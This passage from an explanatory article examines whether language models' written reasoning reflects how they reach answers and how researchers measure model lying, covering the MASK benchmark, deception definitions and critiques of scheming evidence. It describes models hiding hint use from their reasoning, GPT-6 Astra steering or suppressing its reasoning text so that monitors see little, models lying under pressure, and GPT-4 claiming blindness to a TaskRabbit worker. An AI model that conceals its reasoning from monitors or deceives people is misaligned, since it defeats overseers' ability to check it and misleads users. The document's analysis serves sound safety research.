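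This goes too far, because a model's activations are internal states in an ordinary sense. The calculation that produces "aha" might depend on a pattern that appeared only after the previous line exposed an error, or it might depend only on how often people write "aha" at such points. The word doesn't show which is true. To find out, a researcher could look for a pattern that changes just before the word, suppress it, and check whether the model still corrects itself.

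Kambhampati and colleagues also report a study in which people saw a model's answers to questions they could not check for themselves, either alone or with the written reasoning or a summary of it. The added text made people trust the answers more, whether the answers were right or wrong. This is a reason to be careful about showing the text to users, but it is a finding about people's trust and doesn't show whether the text led to the answers. The finding would be just as worrying if the text had led to every answer, because reasoning steps can lead to a wrong answer too.

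### An answer that shows early

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion), neither of which had been trained on swapped text. The models answered four-option multiple-choice questions. The easier ones came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and the harder ones from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

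The researchers tried three ways of predicting the model's final answer from each point in its text. They trained a probe to predict it from the activations up to that point. They also cut the text off and made the model choose an option immediately, which they call forced answering. In the third method, a second language model read the text so far and named the option the first model seemed likely to choose, or replied "N/A".

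On the easier questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the text monitor reached similar accuracy only later. All three methods began near chance on the harder questions and improved gradually. One easy question was about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe gave R1's eventual answer a probability of over 90% before the reasoning began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

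Boppana and colleagues summarized the pattern in one number. They drew a smooth curve of each method's accuracy from the beginning of the text to the end, measured the slopes of the probe's curve and the monitor's curve at every twentieth of the way, and averaged the differences. For example, if the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.85 to 0.95 over the whole text and the monitor's rises steadily from 0.35 to 0.90, the slopes are 0.10 and 0.55, so the result is 0.45. For R1, the result was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones.

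The figure of 0.417 compares how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracies rise, not how far apart they are, so it doesn't mean that about 42% of the reasoning was a performance. If the probe were right 90% of the time throughout and the monitor 20%, the measure would be zero, although the text would reveal very little. The contrast was also smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

The monitor's instructions also affect the measure. Boppana and colleagues told it not to solve the question, to treat a discussion of the options as neutral, and to reply "N/A" when in doubt. These instructions make sense for testing what the text reveals, but they also lower the monitor's early accuracy. A model that goes through the options before choosing one will produce a gap even if it hasn't yet settled on an answer.

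### Predicting an answer and having one

Boppana and colleagues call the probe's output the model's "belief", and they call text "performative" when the model already holds a confident belief but keeps writing without revealing it. But they trained the probe to predict the model's final answer. Stated without the word "belief", their finding is that the probe could often predict that answer from the model's activations before a reader could tell it from the text. This is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the model was only pretending to work on the question.

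Before a regular customer opens the menu, a waiter may correctly predict that she will order the soup. She has not yet made her choice, though, because she may still read the menu, and a new dish might change her mind.

The training labels make this problem worse because they record only R1's final answer. If R1 first leaned towards B and later settled on C, even the activations from when it leaned towards B were labelled C. The probe therefore learned to predict R1's final answer, which may differ from the answer R1 favoured at the time. If a change of mind were predictable from the question, an ideal probe trained this way would choose C from the beginning and show no change.

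The forced answers are better evidence, because they show that the model could already give the answer when someone stopped it. They also don't depend on training a probe, and they gave R1 nearly the same figure on the harder questions, 0.010. But they don't show that later text could no longer have changed the answer. The researchers could have tested this by replacing part of the text with an argument for another option and seeing whether R1 switched.

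The two methods can also give different results. In two smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the text. Interrupting a model partway through its reasoning probably disrupts its answer. But a researcher who had defined "the model knows its answer" by forced answers would have to say that these models knew the answer, partly forgot it, and then gave it anyway.

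Boppana and colleagues also tested whether phrases such as "wait" and "I see now" reflect a change in the model. They looked for steps where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realization, and found 2.0 such steps per hundred in responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, compared with 4.5 in the rest. That difference is more modest than their abstract suggests when it states that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts.

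The evidence on timing was mixed. On the easier questions, R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's output as at other times. The researchers found no such pattern on the harder questions, and the results changed a good deal when they used a different window or threshold.

So an "aha" is some evidence that the probe's confidence was low at some point in the response, but poor evidence that anything changed when the "aha" appeared. Even the link with uncertainty might have another cause. People write "wait" more often when they work on hard questions, and a model trained on their writing could do the same.

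### Tasks that need the text

The opposing case is that some tasks are too long for a model to do without writing out its working. Someone who reads that working then has a chance of noticing what the model is doing. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) summarize this argument in their paper's title, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*.

He and colleagues give a mathematical reason why text can be necessary. To produce one token, a model passes its input through a fixed number of layers. A longer input gives each layer more to process but adds no layers, so the number of sequential steps stays the same. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can start the next pass from there.

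Five cups stand in a row, and a person has a long list of instructions for rearranging them. Following the instructions one at a time is easy, but nobody limited to a fixed number of steps can complete a long enough list. In the version that He and colleagues studied, 60 arrangements are possible, so a guess is right one time in 60.

They call the best accuracy that any such fixed-depth calculation can reach the "ceiling" of a task. If someone replaces a model's text with anything that doesn't depend on what the text contained, such as dots, they prove that

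$$\text{accuracy lost}\;\geq\;\text{accuracy with the text}-\text{ceiling}$$

For long lists of rearrangements, a model can be right at most about 1/60 of the time without the content of its written reasoning. A model that is right 95% of the time with its reasoning must therefore lose at least 93 percentage points of accuracy when that content is removed, however the developer trained it. In experiments on this task, small models trained from scratch were always right with their written reasoning and fell to chance without it.

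Kambhampati and colleagues wrote that no theory causally connects the meaning of the text with the solution. The theorem connects the text's content with the solution, but that content doesn't have to mean anything to a human reader, since a model could keep track of the cups in a private code. Kambhampati and colleagues could therefore accept the theorem and still warn people against reading the text as an explanation. Their maze results don't contradict the theorem either, since a model may be able to solve those mazes without an accurate record.

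He and colleagues also removed the text from existing models as they worked on competition mathematics and similar problems. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens reduced it as much as removing the text. These results are harder to interpret, because the ceiling for such problems is unknown and the text usually states the answer. When the researchers kept only the first part of the text, accuracy depended on how often that part already contained the answer. The models clearly used the text, but they may have copied the answer from it, and removing all the text doesn't show which steps produced that answer.

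Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested individual steps. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step in its written reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The model's usual accuracy on these sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so altered steps mattered more on tasks where it was usually less accurate.

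The difference might have come from the type of alteration, because Jia and Mu had changed numbers and operations in the mathematics problems but changed the wording in the others. To check, they also changed numbers in harder arithmetic problems, and 64.5% of those errors led to wrong answers.

The results don't establish that the written reasoning contributed nothing to the answers on the easy problems, though. Suppose someone changes "plus 2" to "plus 3" in the weekday example, and the model continues, "Two days after Tuesday is Thursday." It has ignored the altered step, but the sentence it wrote next may still have led to its answer. On the hard problems, the model may have answered wrongly partly because it couldn't spot the mistake.

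Model size may also matter. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) had models track four boxes through a series of swaps and write down the positions after each swap. When the researchers altered the written positions, larger models followed the altered version more often than smaller ones. Lanham and colleagues (2023), however, found that larger models depended less on their written reasoning in many tasks. Both findings can be true if larger models can answer many ordinary questions without writing but still rely on the text to keep track of a sequence.

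### Causes that the text leaves out

Even when the text leads to the answer, it may leave out part of the reason for it. Researchers can test this by adding something to the question, such as a hint, that changes the model's answer, then checking whether the text mentions the addition. Jia and Mu cite one such study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), in which models acknowledged using a hint less than 20% of the time.

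OpenAI found a similar omission in GPT-6 Astra when it tested how a patient's opinion affects the model's answers to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the model's written reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them. However, Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

An omission like this shows that the text is an incomplete report, but the stated grounds may still have affected the answer. The opinion may have influenced which grounds the model wrote down, and those grounds may then have led to the answer. A doctor who wants to know whether the model would have given the same advice to a patient with a different opinion can't find out from the reasoning. She would have to remove the opinion and ask again, preferably several times.

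Showing that a report is accurate is harder. A report that mentions the hint might still misdescribe how the model used it. To confirm the report, researchers would have to identify the corresponding steps in the activations and show that changing them changes the answer. Jia and Mu consider this kind of tracing more conclusive than studies that judge the report only from a model's outward behaviour, but note that it has been limited to small case studies.

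### How far developers rely on the text

OpenAI relies partly on written reasoning to watch for misbehaviour. According to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, monitors check the full record of what the model does inside the company, including its written reasoning, and a similar system covers all outside use that involves tools. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final output.

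OpenAI's researchers have known for some time that this might not last. Several of them co-wrote a 2025 paper that described the text as a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Kambhampati and colleagues take such appeals as a sign that even supporters doubt the connection between text and answer. But the experiments on hard tasks suggest that the connection exists, even if it is fragile.

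OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less useful to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mainly because Astra writes less, and sometimes almost nothing. OpenAI thinks Astra has become less likely to write out its reasoning and also has less need to.

Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning much better than GPT-5.6 Sol can. OpenAI gave the models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. In texts of about a thousand tokens, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. In one test, OpenAI told Astra not to reason about a history question at all. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the correct answer. For that question, at least, Astra did not get the answer from the content of the text.

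The UK's AI Security Institute measured how much mathematics Astra can do without written reasoning. According to OpenAI, Astra had a success rate of roughly 50% on competition problems that take people about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol had that rate on problems that take people under 4 minutes. The institute warned that the estimate may be too high if some of the problems appeared in Astra's training data.

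On longer problems, Astra still seems to need to write out its reasoning. OpenAI chose mathematics problems that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to work on them secretly while it did a programming job. It solved some of them, but a monitor that could see everything it wrote noticed every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide reasoning that a task requires. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* calls this conclusion unjustified. The test could have detected successful hiding, because the researchers had set the problems and knew which ones Astra solved. But it covered only one kind of problem, and a model that fails to hide its reasoning about mathematics might still hide other reasoning.

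If OpenAI is right, the main risk is in tasks that Astra can complete without writing anything down. The mathematics results suggest that Astra can complete many more such tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol could, so an empty text from Astra is much less reassuring than it would have been from the older model. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to check its models beyond reading their reasoning.

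## Judging a claim that a model lied

Readers can't detect a lie from a model's written reasoning if the model writes almost none. Another way to check for a lie is to ask the model about the same fact twice, once when it has a reason to give a false answer and once when it doesn't.

Suppose a tour company uses a language model to write brochures and tells it that customers love striking facts. The model writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. This is false, but the model may have picked up a popular misconception, in which case it made a mistake. To lie, it would have to write something it didn't believe. As Smolin and Wilder point out, anyone who measures deception assumes that the model has beliefs. A count of lies therefore depends on how the researchers decided what the model believed.

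### How MASK counts lies

For *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,500 test cases, each about a claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). To find out what a model believes, they ask it about the claim three times, telling it only that it is a helpful assistant. For yes/no claims, they add two questions about related details. They count consistent answers as the model's belief, and record "no belief" if the answers conflict or the model doesn't know.

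In a separate conversation, the researchers give the model a task where a false answer would be useful, such as writing a press statement. In some tasks, the model has to continue a draft that contains a falsehood or stand by a false statement it made earlier. The researchers leave out prompts with supposed new evidence, because these might change the model's belief.

A second language model then reads the replies and records the answer each one gives, if any. If the reply under pressure contradicts the belief, the researchers count it as a lie. They do not count evasive replies as lies, nor any reply from a model with no belief about the claim. The honesty score is the percentage of cases without a lie.

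The table gives some of the results that Ren and colleagues published in 2025. The last two columns follow from the first two.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evasive or no belief | Lies as a share of honest replies and lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 67% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 36% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 49% |

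Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, has the best honesty score of the four, but it was evasive or had no belief in 73% of cases. When it had a belief and gave a clear reply, it lied about half the time.

The same problem affects one of the study's main findings, that models trained with more computing power lied more often. Small models had looked honest partly because they had fewer beliefs to contradict, so the relation weakened when Ren and colleagues excluded the cases where a model had no belief. It disappeared when they also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a lie if the model lied in any of the ten.

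Some later models did much better. On Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard, last updated in September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking switched on scores 95% for honesty, while Llama 4 Maverick scores 50%. The leaderboard uses 500 unpublished cases, and Scale AI warns that unclear beliefs raise a model's score. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* previews tests of seven newer models. Most fit the old pattern, but two were much more honest than expected for their computing power.

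### What the word "lie" adds

Ren and colleagues define belief by consistent answers and leave open whether models believe things as people do. In their sense, "the model lied" means that its reply under pressure contradicted its consistent neutral answers, which people can check from the record. The researchers labelled 150 cases by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict 86.4% of the time, so about one verdict in seven was doubtful.

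Others describe the test in stronger terms. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes it as eliciting models' "underlying beliefs", a phrase that Ren and colleagues also use. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), which relies on the same test, defines lying as "knowingly making false statements intended to be received as true". "Knowingly" implies that the model had the right answer available while it wrote the false one. The neutral answers are only indirect evidence that it did, because they come from other conversations.

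In about a quarter of the cases, the researchers put the relevant fact in the model's instructions and assume, without checking, that the model believes it. This assumption may be reasonable, but in experiments by Slocum and colleagues, models often gave up false claims from their instructions.

After GPT-4o had replied under pressure, Ren and colleagues also asked it a question meant to remove that pressure and show whether it would admit to lying. Its answers agreed with the test's verdict in 83.6% of cases. This supports the claim that GPT-4o could recognize its statements as false. But it might have recognized this only when it reread them, as a person may notice a mistake in an email only when rereading it the next day.

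### Belief as acting on an observation

In 2023, Francis Ward and colleagues proposed defining belief by what an agent does. As Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) restate the definition in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, an agent believes p if it acts as though it had observed that p is true, and would act differently if it had observed that p is false.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates this with a game in which one player knows whether it is weak or strong, and the other wants to attack only a weak opponent. Suppose the first player is weak but gets the second to hold back. The second player would also have held back after seeing a strong opponent, and would have attacked after seeing a weak one. It therefore believes that its opponent is strong.

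The tour company could test its model in a similar way by making three copies of the brochure conversation and asking in each for a list of what an astronaut on the Moon could photograph. Nothing is added to the first copy, a report that the Wall is visible from the Moon is added to the second, and a report that it isn't is added to the third. If only the second list includes the Wall, the model acts as though the Wall is not visible when it has no report. If all three lists are the same, the task can't show what the model believes about the Wall.

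This test takes place in the same conversation where the model wrote the false sentence. That is an advantage over MASK, because Smolin and Wilder found that a model's beliefs can differ between conversations. But someone has to invent a suitable task for every claim.

Ward and colleagues also define deception. An agent deceives someone about p if it intentionally influences that person's decision, the person believes p although p is false, and the agent doesn't believe p itself. To judge intention, they ask whether the agent would still have had the same reason to act if the outcome had been guaranteed. If the model would have been just as ready to leave out the Moon as to mention it once the customers were sure to book, it mentioned the Moon to get them to book. Ren and colleagues don't check intention in each case, but they tried to write prompts in which a false answer would plausibly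 mislead someone.

The two approaches also differ on how to judge a model that has no belief. A salesman who has no idea whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, but says it is to sell a tour, deceives his customers under Ward's definition. Ren and colleagues would record "no belief" for a model that did the same, and therefore no lie, so a good honesty score doesn't rule out this kind of deception.

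### Three answers out of five

Suppose the tour company asks its model about the Wall in five neutral conversations. The model answers three times that the Wall is not visible from the Moon and twice that it is. Let p be the brochure's claim that the Wall is visible from the Moon.

If the company takes the majority answer as the model's belief, the model believed not-p and lied in the brochure. If the company requires all five answers to agree, the model had no belief and didn't lie.

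The company could instead estimate a hidden belief with the two-state model. Suppose that the model answers not-p 90% of the time if it believes not-p and 20% of the time if it doesn't, and that the two possibilities were equally likely at the start. Then

$$P(\text{believes not-}p)=\frac{0.9^3\times 0.1^2}{0.9^3\times 0.1^2+0.2^3\times 0.8^2}=0.59$$

| Answers of not-p out of five | Majority rule | Unanimity rule | Probability that it believes not-p |
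|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Lied | Lied | Over 0.99 |
| 4 | Lied | No belief | 0.98 |
| 3 | Lied | No belief | 0.59 |
| 2 | Did not lie | No belief | 0.04 |

If the assumed rates are right, a model that believes not-p gives five matching answers only 59% of the time, so the unanimity rule misses 41% of such beliefs. The majority rule misses fewer than 1%, but it also leads us to attribute the belief to the model in about 6% of the cases where the model doesn't have it.

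The estimate of 0.59 is less precise than it looks because it depends on rates the company assumed. A model with no view about the Wall might guess, and so answer not-p half the time. Changing the assumed rate for such a model from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the probability from 0.59 to 0.19.

### What each verdict justifies

Researchers can use either rule to compute a score if they choose it in advance and apply it to every model, but the choice can change the score considerably. Suppose they test 1,000 false claims, and the model believes that half of them are false. At the assumed rates, they should expect the model to answer not-p three times and p twice on about 62 claims. If the model asserts all 62 under pressure, the majority rule counts all of them as lies and the unanimity rule counts none. The two-state estimate suggests that about 36 of them contradict a belief.

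None of the verdicts allows a confident prediction. Someone who takes "it lied" to mean that a belief has been discovered would expect the model to answer not-p in the next neutral conversation with a probability of 0.9, but the probability is only 0.61 after accounting for uncertainty about the belief. To predict what the model will write in the next brochure, the company would have to run the brochure task several more times. When Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt once, GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of cases, but when they ran each prompt ten times, it lied at least once in 63.0% of cases.

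Blaming the model would require more evidence than any of these verdicts provides. We would not normally call a person a liar on a probability of 0.59, and for a model we would also need a reason to think that blame is appropriate at all. But the company should correct the false statement it printed, whatever the model believed. Starace and colleagues likewise argue that developers remain responsible for a deceptive system even if they don't understand how it works.

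The company can change how it trains the model without first settling what the model believes. The model's answers about the Wall are unreliable in neutral conversations, so teaching it the fact would help under any of the verdicts. If it had answered not-p all five times, teaching it more facts would probably not help, and the company should instead train it to keep to its answer when a task rewards a false one.

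Training a model to get a better score is riskier, because the model can reduce its measured lies by answering neutral questions inconsistently. Developers should therefore check that the percentage of honest replies rises as the percentage of lies falls. xAI reports that honesty training reduced its model's rate of lying, but readers can't tell from that figure alone whether the model became more honest or more evasive.

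### The lesson from the chimpanzees

Claims that models lie are often part of a larger claim that they are "scheming", or secretly pursuing goals their developers would not want. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare the evidence for scheming with research from the 1960s and 1970s that tried to teach apes human language. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute and want better evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

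A chimpanzee called Washoe famously signed "water" and "bird" when she first saw a swan. She may have been inventing a name for it, but nobody had worked out how often she would produce such a fitting pair of signs by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realizing it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeatedly asking for an orange.

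Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on scheming. Many claims rest on anecdotes, experiments often lack control conditions, researchers rarely say what would count as scheming, and they describe the results in mental terms that the evidence doesn't support. In one well-known anecdote, GPT-4 told a worker on the website TaskRabbit that it was blind so that he would solve a CAPTCHA for it. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

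In another study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. Summerfield and colleagues object that this may show only that models follow instructions. They also compare a model with an actor, who may play a gangster convincingly without being willing to hurt anyone off stage.

They say that deception requires an agent to mislead another with false information while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts, and that researchers who can't show both should be cautious about using the word "deception". They praise Ward's paper for defining the term carefully.

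Their comparison with a tennis player who calls a good serve out shows why a single false statement proves little. She may have cheated or misjudged the ball, and we can only tell by watching whether she keeps doing it. We would learn more by checking whether her mistakes usually favour her and whether she judges serves correctly when no point depends on them. MASK runs something like that last check on language models, so it avoids the worst faults of the anecdotes.

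The objection about following instructions still applies to MASK, because many of its prompts give the model a job to do for an employer. According to Scale AI, 15% to 25% of the prompts in most categories directly ask the model to take a position that contradicts its belief, and about half do in the disinformation category. As a control, researchers could give the model the same task but say that the text is for a play. If the model made the false statement equally often in both versions, the score would be weak evidence of its readiness to mislead people, although a false brochure it wrote for an employer would still mislead readers.

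### Whether a behavioural definition is enough to manage risk

Starace and colleagues argue that a definition based on behaviour can be tested without making claims about a machine's mind. They use Ward's definition in a scheme for grading research on deceptive AI, modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. The grade depends on how serious and reversible the possible harm is, how many people it could affect, whether they are especially vulnerable, and how many ethical principles the research could violate if misused. The worst rating determines the level of precautions.

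This is a good reply to someone who would postpone precautions until philosophers agree about belief. The tour company, like the shop with its returns chatbot, can act on the model's behaviour alone.

Summerfield and colleagues reject the argument that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because scheming would be so dangerous. They say that judging evidence by how much is at stake leads to groupthink and damages the field's credibility. People can take precautions without exaggerating the evidence. If a lie could be disastrous, a probability of 0.59 that the model lied may be more than enough reason to switch it off, but the report should still give the probability as 0.59.

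Others say that a model's ability to scheme is dangerous enough, whether or not it tends to do so. Summerfield and colleagues reply that this is a different order of risk, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. Real models may not be fully compliant. When Ren and colleagues instructed two older Llama models to be honest, the models' honesty scores rose by about 12 and 9 points, but both still lied in some cases.

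A clear definition doesn't ensure that the score measures the danger, or that anyone acts on the score. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, xAI set a limit of 50% for dishonesty on MASK. A week after publishing its framework, it announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that had a rate of 71.9%. xAI said the result was not a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. That may be true, but it needs separate evidence about how people will use the model and what harm it could do in those uses.

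### A checklist for reading a report of lying

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models. Most of the papers describing these tests defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Readers often have to look for the following information themselves.

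1. How did the researchers decide what the model believed? Replace "lied" with their definition and see whether the conclusion still follows.
2. How often was the model honest, lying, evasive or without a belief? A single honesty score can hide a model that rarely commits itself.
3. Would another reasonable rule change the verdict? For a single case, look for the individual neutral answers.
4. What did the instructions ask for? Look for a control that separates following an instruction from trying to mislead someone.
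5. How many times did they run the test, and how often did people agree with the automatic judge?
6. Did they use the same version of the test for every model? A widely used implementation of MASK was at first stricter about belief than the original paper, which would tend to reduce the number of lies.
7. What does the report want the reader to do? Comparing scores requires a fixed rule, predicting behaviour requires repeated tests in similar situations, and blaming the model requires evidence of what it knew and intended.
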